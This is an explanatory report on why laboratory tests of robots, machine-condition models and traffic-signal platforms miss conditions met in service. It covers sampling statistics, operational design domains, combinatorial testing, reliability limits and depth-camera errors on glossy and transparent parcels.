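# Dependencies that laboratory tests miss in deployed robots, maintenance models and traffic platforms

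## What the three systems do and what they depend on

Engineers normally test an automated system under conditions they control before a warehouse, factory or city starts using it. They may use a physical rig, a simulation or a benchmark dataset, which is a fixed collection of recordings with known answers that different teams can use to compare their methods. This report calls all of these *laboratory tests*. A system is *in service* once it works at a real site, where the tester no longer chooses what it encounters. Good laboratory results often carry over to service. When they don't, the measurement may still have been sound, but the system may have relied on something that the test rarely or never varied, or didn't include. This can happen to very different systems, including the three in this report: a robot arm that picks parcels, a model that flags failing machinery from its vibration,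 and a platform that sets traffic signals.

*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes Robin, Amazon's fleet of robot arms that stand beside conveyor belts and lift parcels one at a time out of a pile. Each arm uses an overhead colour image and a depth camera, which estimates the distance to each point in its view. Software outlines the separate parcels, labels their material and fits a flat plane to each surface. It then estimates the probability of success for each candidate pick, which combines a contact point, a tilt for the gripper and a choice among eight suction cups. The software ranks the picks, and the arm carries out the first one it can reach without a collision. A pick succeeds if exactly one parcel arrives on the mobile robot that carries it off. It fails if the software finds no workable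 pick, if the arm drops the parcel, or if it moves two parcels together. Li and colleagues observe that most research on judging grasps takes place in controlled laboratories, where the objects can be rigid, flat or already separated. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) uses more realistic test workcells, which resemble a fulfilment centre.

A vibration model uses the signal from an accelerometer, a motion sensor on the housing of a pump, fan or gearbox. When a ball in a bearing rolls over a crack in its track, it makes a tiny knock, and the knocks repeat at a rate set by the shaft's speed and the bearing's dimensions. The model takes in a stretch of this signal and outputs a fault label or a score for the machine's condition. Researchers usually test it on recordings from a rig, where they have damaged some bearings on purpose or run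 them until they failed, and check whether its answers match the known state of each bearing. The percentage of right answers can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the others. Li and colleagues point out that a program that always predicted success would be right on over 94% of Robin's picks, so they use the AUROC instead. This measure is also common in machine monitoring, where it is the probability that a model scores a random faulty case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

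A traffic-signal platform uses counts and speeds from road detectors, cameras or vehicles that report their position to set how long each approach has a green light and in what order. Some platforms also use perimeter control, or gating, which limits the traffic entering an area to prevent congestion there. Developers judge a platform by average delay, queue length or completed trips, summed over the roads in the calculation. Trials on live streets are slow and can disrupt drivers' journeys, so developers mostly test in simulation, sending software vehicles through a copy of the road network with traffic demand that they choose. The copy covers a limited area, and its *model boundary* is the edge of the area whose effects the calculation counts. A car waiting outside that boundary may not add to the total delay.

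### Dependencies, and three ways to miss them

Here, a *dependency* is a relation in which success or safety relies on something the test does not examine. Either the system needs some condition, or something else needs what the system monitors or affects. The robot needs parcel surfaces from which its camera can get a usable distance. The vibration model scores a machine's condition, but the score does not reflect what else needs that machine. If two identical pumps have identical bearing damage, the model correctly gives them the same score, even if one fills a wash tank and the other circulates cooling water without which an emergency shutdown fails. The traffic platform has dependencies in both directions. Its gating works only while the roads outside have room for the waiting cars, and the buses and ambulances on those roads need the junctions that a queue may block.

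Timing a commute shows three ways a test can miss a dependency. Someone considering a job across town times the drive on twenty trips, all on Sundays. It rains on one trip, although in that city it rains on one working day in four. Rain is an *under-sampled condition*, one that occurs in the test but less often than in service. The day of the week is a *fixed condition*, one that varies in service but has a single value throughout the test. The driver's partner also needs the household's only car for the school run, but the timed trips don't account for this. It is an *omitted condition*, a condition or consequence that the test or model does not represent at all.

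More trips of the same kind help only with the rain. After two hundred Sundays the driver knows a good deal about wet roads and still nothing about Monday. Finding out about Monday is easy, but somebody has to think of changing the day. The school run calls for a different question altogether, because no reading on the stopwatch, on any day or in any weather, bears on it. (How many trials a rare condition demands is a matter of sampling statistics, and the numbers can get large.)

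Each label applies to a condition in a particular test, so the same condition can have different labels in different tests, as depth-camera noise does. *Can you pick that?*, by Majumdar, Suay and Grollman, draws on experience at Plus One Robotics, which builds vision systems for warehouse robots. The noise in the company's sensors changes with distance, material, temperature and ambient light. Much research instead uses simulated data with either no noise, which omits the condition, or noise whose character never changes, which fixes it. The paper reports that methods from that research often fail on the company's real data. A recording from a working warehouse would be better, but would probably still contain few unusual parcels, because gathering data during production hours is expensive and promotional packaging turns up that no earlier recording contains.

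Laboratory tests usually hold surface finish fixed, by using only matt cardboard boxes, or under-sample reflective and transparent packaging, by including only a handful of glossy bags in the dataset. They usually omit the safety function behind a pump and the queue beyond the edge of a traffic model, because a bearing rig has no emergency shutdown and a simulated district has no roads outside it.

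The robot model also omits conditions that affect its results. Li and colleagues state that it assumes its inputs contain everything needed to tell whether a pick will succeed. They name one factor that violates this assumption, the distribution of weight inside the parcel. They also found that a sizeable portion of the failures came from causes outside the inputs, such as worn suction cups. The model had trained on more than 394,000 picks, but more picks with the same inputs would not have enabled it to identify a worn cup, because no input recorded the cups' condition.

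### The operational design domain

A system's *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars, is the stated range of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) quotes the definition in J3016, a standard from the vehicle-engineering body SAE. That definition covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a similar definition that extends to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026). Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, applies the idea to a hypothetical mobile warehouse robot. Its makers validate it for mapped aisles with the lighting, floors and traffic they expect there,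 but not for loading docks.

Christensen and colleagues explain that such a document has two parts. One lists the parameters and their ranges, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude. The other states how the parameters affect one another. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed, and the right landing speed depends on weather and visibility. The ranges are often obvious, but the relations are much harder to define, and Christensen and colleagues consider some of them almost impossible to define beforehand. A parcel robot's domain might give the heaviest parcel, the height of the belt and the brightness of the hall. Each could be right on its own, yet the camera could still fail on a glossy bag under one particular lamp.

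A written domain can list only what somebody thought of. Experts traditionally write one by hand early in development, when they have little or no service experience to consult. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people at car-industry suppliers, carmakers, a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. Assumptions about the system's surroundings often went undocumented, which makes them hard for a later tester to vary, and the developers who built the functions had little part in defining those surroundings. Interviewees also disagreed on the order of work. One described starting from the intended use and searching for the conditions it would meet, while another started from a first version of the domain and derived the uses from it. The sample is small and covers one industry, so warehouse firms may do better or worse.

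*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists factors for validating self-driving vehicles and notes that any such list is unlikely to be complete. Excerpts from the list, published on a blog, range from road camber and glare to local customs of giving way. A 2020 post on the same blog, *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)*, defines a *surprise* as something that nobody realised belonged in the operational design domain. The post treats a surprise as a defect in the domain's description, separate from an ordinary software bug. The program may do exactly what its specification requires even though the specification is incomplete.

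One response is to let recorded data draw the boundary. In the method of Christensen and colleagues, each recorded operating condition $x_i$ becomes an anchor point. A local function $\alpha_i$ has the value 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The method then combines all $N$ of these functions:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A new condition $x$ lies inside the domain if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold, which the method sets using held-out recordings. One close neighbour brings $\alpha(x)$ near 1. Two neighbours at moderate distance, each contributing 0.5, give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The advantage is that the domain automatically includes combinations no expert would have written down, provided they occurred during recording.

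But $x$ has only the coordinates that somebody chose to record. If a warehouse logs belt speed, parcel size and light level, a glossy parcel and a matt one of the same size have the same $x$, so the formula treats them alike. Using the raw camera image instead creates a different problem. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), images have so many dimensions that every new image is far from every earlier one, which makes it hard to define what "covered by the training data" means.

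An operational design domain states what a system needs from its surroundings. For a vibration model that monitors a pump, it might list shaft speed, load and sensor position. It was not designed to record what else stops when the pump stops, and the model could stay within those limits for years without anyone asking. That question belongs to the analysis of risk, which the National Academies define as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A vibration score helps estimate how often a machine might fail. It does not measure the machine's *criticality*, which is how severe the consequences of a failure would be, regardless of how likely the failure is.

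### How well each case is documented

Research papers directly support the claim that depth cameras have trouble with difficult surfaces, although much of the evidence comes from related cases rather than shiny parcels. *Pickalo* (2026), on a low-cost robot for picking parts out of bins, reports that standard depth cameras often produce inaccurate images of reflective metal. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) lists reflective surfaces in warehouses among the causes of invalid readings and calls the problem persistent in the setting its team tested. However, its robots were navigating rather than picking, and one of its main tests took place in a university corridor with polished floors and glass. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) covers transparent packaging. Its robot, which emptied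 bins of 30 bags, could not always tell where one clear bag ended and the next began, so it sometimes carried several at once.

Black parcels absorb the infrared light that the depth camera uses. *Any to Full* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that grasping in a working warehouse cell succeeded on only 28% of these difficult parcels, and on 91.6% after the researchers added software to fill in the missing distances. To obtain true distances for comparison, they gave the parcels a reflective surface, which the camera could read, so reflective materials do not always cause problems. These papers are strong evidence that a surface can make a depth camera fail at work. They are weaker evidence on how many failed picks in an ordinary warehouse come from shiny wrapping, and Li and colleagues single out the suction cups as the cause in Amazon's fleet.

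Queues at the edges of controlled areas also appear in research papers, in simulations and in measurements on real roads. Cars that a signal holds back from a district have to wait somewhere, unless their drivers change route, travel at another time or stay at home, so the basic mechanism needs little proof. Evidence is needed on the size of the effect and on whether drivers inside the district save more time than others lose at its edge.

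The maintenance case differs in that it rests mainly on an argument from reliability engineering. Likelihood and criticality are separate quantities, so a model that estimates only likelihood cannot determine criticality. Some support comes from accidents in which a safety function failed together with a machine it needed. Those were not failures of learned vibration models, though, and no published investigation seems to trace an accident to one. The argument can be right about what the model's score omits without such an accident, but without one nobody can say how often ranking repairs by the score alone has harmed a plant.

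## The statistics of why laboratory tests miss conditions

A system's failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs as well as on how well the system copes with it. Suppose an engineer sorts a robot's picks by condition, so that each pick falls under exactly one. Let $w_c$ be the share of picks under condition $c$, and $p_c$ the probability that a pick under that condition fails. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

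$$F = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

Moving the robot from a laboratory to a warehouse may leave every $p_c$ unchanged. The weights change because, in the laboratory, the tester sets them, often unintentionally, by choosing which parcels to test.

A hypothetical robot fails on 40% of glossy bags and 1% of all other items. Glossy bags make up 5% of its picks in service but 0.5% in the laboratory.

- In service: 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%
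- In the laboratory: 0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 1.2%

The warehouse has about two and a half times as many failures as the laboratory result would suggest, even though both figures are correct and the robot is the same.

A short test may not reveal this. The chance that 200 laboratory picks include no glossy bag is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The robot also handles most glossy bags successfully, so the chance of making 200 picks without failing on one is about 67%. A thousand picks would cut that to about 14%, and more trials help in the same way with any under-sampled condition. They would not help if the laboratory used only matt boxes, because the weight on glossy bags would stay at zero. Nor would they help with an omitted consequence, which has no term in the sum.

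### What a run without failures shows

Some tests end without a single failure, which is good news but doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If $n$ independent trials each fail with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

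Two hundred clean trials therefore give a bound of about 1.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without meeting a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon cannot rule out a 3% risk of it.

The bound applies to the mix of conditions in the trials. The invented robot has about a 9% chance of completing 200 laboratory picks without a failure. If it did, its testers would conclude that the failure rate is at most 1.5%. That bound is correct for their laboratory but is about half the failure rate in the warehouse.

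Calculating the bound separately for each condition shows the gap. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups of patients, such as one age group. For the robot, 200 laboratory picks include one glossy bag on average, and one success gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate for glossy bags, which is almost useless. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 picks of glossy bags without a failure. Because glossy bags make up 0.5% of the laboratory's picks, this requires about 60,000 picks in total. The 300 glossy-bag picks must also be independent. Picking the same bag 300 times, like measuring one bearing repeatedly, gives far less evidence than picking 300 different bags.

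### Combinations of conditions

When a glossy bag arrives in a warehouse, its angle, the belt speed and the lighting also vary. Ten such conditions with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A robot making one pick every ten seconds could try each combination once in about a week, if somebody could rearrange the scene that quickly. Making 300 picks of each would take more than five years.

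Software testers have the same problem. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ possible settings. Most budgets cover a few hundred tests. Testers get around this with combinatorial testing, which relies on failures needing only a few conditions to coincide. Kuhn (2012) gives the example of a fault that appears when an altitude setting is zero and a flow rate is below 2.2 litres a minute. Any test that meets both conditions will expose the fault, whatever the other settings are.

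The tester therefore looks for a small set of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array. With three conditions of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Wrapping | Overhead lamp | Belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | matt | off | slow |
| 2 | matt | on | fast |
| 3 | glossy | off | fast |
| 4 | glossy | on | slow |

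The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions, because one test of ten conditions covers 45 pairs at once. Ten conditions with three values each have 405 pairs of values, so the ideal minimum is nine tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that real arrays may need two or three times the ideal number. The four tests in the table would miss a failure that needs a glossy bag, a lit lamp and a fast belt together, so the tester has to decide whether to cover pairs, triples or larger combinations of conditions.

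Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a data system under development at NASA to find out how many conditions combine to cause real failures, and compared the results with earlier studies. One of those studies covered 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, and 109 of the recalls were described in enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. Testing every pair of conditions would have detected 97% of the 109 flaws, and the most complex one needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. But pair testing exposed only about half of the bugs in two components of the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission.

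NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, has since extended the finding. Its *Our Research Program* states that no failure in thousands of reports involved more than six variables. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors, but notes that this can't guarantee finding every defect.

It is less clear how far these results apply to a robot's camera. Kuhn and colleagues, who studied software faults, warn that the method may work less well where failures depend on sequences of events. They also note that a tester has to divide a continuous quantity, such as an angle, into classes and assume that the system behaves the same way within each. The software faults in their examples appear whenever the right settings coincide, but the invented robot fails on only 40% of glossy bags, so a single trial with one would miss the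 problem 60% of the time.

A covering array, like a written operational design domain, can include only what somebody thought to list. According to the Dr. Dobb's interview *Conversations*, combinatorial testing is effective only if testers first identify the inputs and their possible values. For example, Kuhn and colleagues class the Ariane 5 rocket disaster as a failure with a single trigger, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4 had reached, which made a numerical conversion fail. A covering array would have exposed that fault only if somebody had listed the higher velocity.

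### Failure rates too low to measure

Unlike dropped parcels, the failures that worry designers of aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems are so rare that testing may never produce one. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they note that the cost rarely allows more than ten. A single failure would also give a very poor estimate of the rate.

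Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. They assume a constant failure rate and an observer with no earlier opinion about it. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give only even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion hours of observation or some other evidence. A strong prior belief can replace the missing hours, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief rather than the test.

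Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Testers tend to meet the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and its repair improves the system less. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini tabulate from a command and control system, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

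Designers may instead have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that even if the true rate of joint failure were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. In the weighted sum, the versions share the conditions in which $p_c$ is high.

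These limits depend on the system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's figures include an exception, a system that receives one input a month in service but can process ten a second on test, and so would need only 16 days of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they proposed a fixed numerical limit, and they accept that cheap computing makes much longer simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers are correct. A simulator can make $n$ in the 3/$n$ rule very large, but its trials include only the conditions that somebody programmed.

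According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of system but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Learned models are even further from that level of reliability. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is considered excellent on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers expect of critical subsystems. Errors per photograph and subsystem failure rates are different measures, but the National Academies consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

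### Models with equal scores

In the weighted sum, each $p_c$ is a property of one finished system. With machine learning, training the same model again can change $p_c$ in conditions outside the laboratory test while barely changing the test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training procedure could produce many models that score equally well on data like its training data. The engineer can't tell these models apart by their scores, so arbitrary details of training determine which one the engineer gets.

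An epidemic model shows how this happens. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with five infectious days and a rate of 0.35 with twenty both give 0.3, so they fit the early data equally well. Their later forecasts differ, and D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of such forecasts whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart.

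They then trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's rank on the ordinary photographs predicted little about its rank on the pixelated ones, so choosing the top scorer would not have helped much.

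The problem also appeared in a model that looks for diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions with different random starts and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Their results varied more on those images than on the standard test. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

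A retrained warehouse picking model can therefore pass the same test as its predecessor but handle glossy bags differently. The size of this effect varies a lot, though. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the 50 classifiers averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. The choice of seed mattered much less there than the drop in accuracy that all 50 shared.

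### Oversampling the hard conditions

Testers don't have to accept the weights that chance gives them. They can put glossy bags in front of the robot as often as they like and correct for it afterwards. If $k_c$ of the $n_c$ trials under condition $c$ fail, the estimate for service is

$$\hat F = \sum_c w_c^{\text{service}}\,\frac{k_c}{n_c}$$

Suppose the laboratory divides its 200 picks equally and sees 40 failures in 100 glossy bags and one failure in 100 other parcels. The raw failure rate is 20.5%, but glossy bags make up only 5% of parcels in the warehouse. Weighting each group by its share of warehouse parcels gives 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%, the correct rate in service. The standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, slightly better than the 1.2 points from 200 picks sampled at random in the warehouse, and the testers also learn which parcels cause the trouble. A laboratory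 can therefore correct for under-sampling without making more picks.

However, the correction requires knowing the share of each kind of bag in service. If a sales promotion raises the share of glossy bags to 15%, the failure rate becomes 6.85%, but a warehouse that doesn't record wrapping has to guess the share. The laboratory's glossy bags must also resemble those in service, or the 40% failure rate measured in the laboratory will not apply. Littlewood and Strigini cautioned in 1993 that testers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to describe the demands of an environment well enough to relate the two. Reweighting works where someone has described the conditions that matter well enough to do so.

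The estimate $\hat F$ leaves out conditions that nobody has recognised. If these make up a share $u$ of picks in service, and the robot fails with probability $p_u$ under them, the full failure rate is $(1-u)\hat F + u\,p_u$. The laboratory results can't be used to determine $u$, but if it were 2%, the hypothetical robot's failure rate could be anywhere from 2.9% to 4.9%, depending on $p_u$.

### Why testers keep tests narrow

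Testers have good reasons to hold so much constant. A repeatable test lets an engineer attribute a change in the result to a change in the machine. If the lighting and the parcels also vary, the same comparison needs many more trials. Each added condition also costs money, because it takes roughly 300 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1%. Tests at a customer's site can interrupt work there, and some trials are too dangerous to run outside the laboratory. An engineer can run a bearing to destruction on a rig, but would not do the same to a pump that cools a working plant.

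Comparability matters most to researchers, who need the same dataset and the same score to tell whether one method beats another. Even then, the result depends on the weights. Suppose a second robot fails on 5% of glossy bags and 2% of other parcels. In the laboratory it fails on 2.0% of picks, compared with 1.2% for the first robot. In the warehouse it fails on 2.15%, compared with 2.95% for the first, so a buyer who went by the laboratory ranking would choose the robot that fails more often in the warehouse.

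## Controlled tests of robot sensing on reflective and transparent packaging

A depth camera uses light to measure distance, so its readings depend on how a surface reflects it. Matt cardboard scatters light in all directions, so some of it reaches the camera from almost any angle. Glossy film and foil reflect most of the light in one direction, while clear plastic lets most of it through. All three common kinds of depth camera have trouble with glossy and clear materials, but their errors differ.

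### How the cameras measure distance

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software takes a small patch of the left image, looks along the same row of the right image for the best match, and counts how many pixels the patch has shifted. Near objects shift more than distant ones. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the gap between the lenses and $d$ the shift, the distance is

$$z = \frac{fb}{d}$$

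With $f$ = 600 pixels, $b$ = 5 cm and $d$ = 30 pixels, the distance is 600 × 0.05 / 30 = 1.0 m. If the software picks the wrong patch, it calculates 0.91 m when it measures $d$ as 33 pixels and 1.11 m when it measures 27.

Plain film has few marks to match, so the software may find nothing and leave a hole in the depth image. It may also match a reflection. If flat glossy film lies 1 m below the camera and a lamp hangs 2 m above the film, the lamp's reflection appears 2 m behind the film from both lenses. The shift is then 10 pixels, and the software calculates a distance of 3 m even though the match is perfect. On a clear bag, the software may match marks on the contents or the belt underneath.

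The formula also implies that the same mismatch causes a larger depth error at greater distances. A one-pixel mismatch changes the depth estimate by about $z^2/(fb)$, which is 3.3 cm at 1 m and 0.8 cm at half a metre. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured this effect with a stereo camera mounted on a robot's wrist. On a flat patch of table, the random error was 0.17 mm when the camera was 12.5 cm away and 2.71 mm, about 16 times as large, at five times that distance. However, the share of pixels with no reading was higher at the nearest distances (17.5%) than at the farthest (3.4%), with a peak of 22.1% in between.

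A structured-light camera replaces one of the lenses with a projector that casts a known pattern of infrared dots or stripes onto the scene. Software finds where each part of the pattern appears in the camera's image and uses the same formula, with $b$ now the gap between projector and lens. Blank cardboard is no longer a problem because the projector supplies the marks. Foil can deflect a dot away from the lens, leaving a hole in the depth map, or onto the carton next to it, producing a false distance. Dots can also pass through clear film and land on whatever is below.

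A time-of-flight camera sends out infrared light and measures how long it takes to return, either directly or from the shift in a rapid pattern of brightness. Light takes 6.7 nanoseconds to reach a surface 1 m away and return, and a distance error of 1 cm corresponds to a timing error of less than a tenth of a nanosecond. A basic camera gives one distance for each pixel even when light arrives by several paths. If a bag's film at 1.00 m returns a quarter of the light reaching a pixel and the belt at 1.10 m returns the rest, the pixel reads about 1.08 m, where there may be no surface. Light that bounces from foil to a neighbouring carton before returning travels further, so the surface seems too distant.

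In *HDCNet*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the problems with projected light to the assumption that a surface scatters the light back towards the receiver, and add that room lighting can also distort the readings. Majumdar and colleagues show that two popular camera models produce different patterns of noise on the same package, and warn that noise generally gets worse at the capture speeds that production needs. A slow, careful test of one camera may therefore reveal little about how another will perform on a busy line.

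### From a wrong distance to a failed pick

Suppose a robot with a rigid suction cup has to lift a glossy bag 1.0 m from its camera. If the depth reading is 0.91 m, the cup stops 9 cm above the bag and draws in air without forming a seal. If the reading is 1.11 m, the arm tries to reach a point 11 cm below the surface and drives the cup into the bag. Errors that vary across the bag also affect the angle of approach. If one side of a 20 cm surface reads 3 cm too high, the plane the software fits to it tilts by about 8.5°, and the cup may touch at only one edge.

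A hole in the depth data can leave the software with no place to put the suction cup, or make one parcel look like two. Clear bags can cause the opposite mistake, making several look like one, as in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, where the robot sometimes picked up several bags at once.

Robots can detect some of these failures. The packing robot in *OPA-Pack* (2025) monitors the vacuum pressure in its suction cup, and if a pick fails, it scans the scene again and retries. Retrying works well when the error was random. A reflection from a fixed lamp could easily produce the same wrong distance on the second scan, unless the failed attempt has moved the bag. Pressure readings also come too late to prevent a collision.

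### Early benchmarks

Amazon held its first Picking Challenge in Seattle in 2015. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a warehouse shelf. The organisers chose 25 products in advance, some with reflective covers, which they knew were difficult for many depth sensors. Most sensors failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. The winning team picked ten correct items and scored 148 of a possible 190 points, but about half of the 26 teams scored zero. All the teams together picked only 36 correct items, far too few to measure the effect of any one surface.

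The most useful observation concerned a rubber duck, which the supplier sometimes shipped in a plastic bag and sometimes without one. The bag dramatically affected the robots' perception. The organisers let each team choose which version to use, which was fair to the competitors but made packaging a fixed condition. Correll and colleagues note that an industrial robot would have to handle both versions.

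*The ACRV Picking Benchmark* (Leitner, Tow and colleagues, 2016) specifies 42 objects, a common IKEA shelf and printed stencils showing where to put each item, so that any laboratory can repeat the test. The team's robot, which had come sixth of 16 in Amazon's 2016 challenge, attempted four arrangements three times each. It picked 9 of 12 items in the easiest arrangement, 4 of 12 and 1 of 12 in the next two, and 0 of 18 in the hardest.

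Reflective and black objects left holes in the depth data, and the software could not reliably separate one object from another. Leitner and colleagues blame holes left by black objects for some of the failures in the third arrangement. The harder arrangements also had soft objects, tighter packing and items as small as a nail, which the suction cup was not designed to lift, so the steep fall in the scores does not measure the effect of surface finish alone.

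Some of the test surroundings were easier for the robot than a warehouse. Leitner and colleagues covered the back of the shelf with cardboard, partly to help the robot's perception. They also mention that shelves with reflective floors, such as those in Amazon's challenge, produced depth data that differed greatly from a computer model of the shelf. In both benchmarks, the product's wrapping and the surface behind it both affected sensing.

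### Grasping clear, shiny and black objects

Newer experiments isolate the effect of depth data better because researchers keep the robot and objects the same and change only how the software obtains distances. Many use *depth completion*, in which a trained model uses the colour image to fill in missing distances.

Xie and colleagues placed nine clear or reflective household items on a table and had a two-fingered robot try to grasp each one five times. A standard grasp-planning program succeeded on 7 of 45 attempts (15.6%) with the camera's raw depth and on 34 of 45 (75.6%) with completed depth. Nearly all of the gain came from the seven bottles, where successes rose from 3 to 28 out of 35. A reflective foam board improved from three successes to five, while a reflective box stayed at one out of five. Five attempts are too few to say much about the box, but the result gives no reason to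 assume that a method that works on clear bottles will also work on foil.

Xie and colleagues trained their model on two image datasets of clear and shiny objects, one of which covers 51 kinds of everyday item. They don't say whether the nine test items were new to the model or whether they varied the lighting. The comparison is therefore good evidence that missing depth caused most of the failures in that setup, but much weaker evidence about how the model would perform on unfamiliar packaging under different lighting.

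Zhou and colleagues tested conditions closer to a warehouse's, using black parcels that absorb a time-of-flight camera's light. They ran 36 paired trials, 12 for each of three sizes, and kept the package, its position and the lighting the same within each pair. Raw depth gave a 39% success rate, but about a third of those picks deformed the package. (The 28% given earlier counts only picks that did no damage.) Completed depth raised the success rate to 100%, with 91.6% undeformed. The model was trained on synthetic scenes and not tuned on warehouse images, so the packages were new to it. Lighting can't explain the improvement, since it was the same within each pair, but the trials don't show how either version would cope if it changed.

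They also estimate that about 0.5% of warehouse items are in black packages. If the trial packages were typical, a million items would include 5,000 black ones, and the number the robot dropped, missed or deformed would fall from about 3,600 to 420. The overall success rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. Xie and colleagues give no comparable share for clear or shiny items, which would presumably differ a lot between a warehouse that ships books and one that ships clothes in polythene. The grasping trials measure $p_c$, the failure rate for one kind of item, but a site has to count its own parcels to find the weight $w_c$.

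Another approach is to do without the depth camera. The robot in *MG-Grasp* (2026) takes four colour images from different positions and reconstructs the scene from them. It succeeded on 35 of 40 grasps in the main tabletop scenes but only 11 of 20 with transparent objects. Transparent objects evidently remained difficult, although the objects differed between the two tests, so transparency may not account for the whole gap.

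*Monocular One-Shot Metric-Depth Alignment for RGB-Based Robot Grasping* (2025) reports a test of software that estimated distances to ten transparent objects from colour images. To get the true distances, the researchers replaced each object with an opaque one of the same shape. When the objects stood on a table, 73% of the estimates were within about 5% of the true distance. When they lay in a tote, a type of warehouse container, this fell to 57%. The researchers suggest that the tote looked too different from the images used to tune the software. The objects' position had also changed, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

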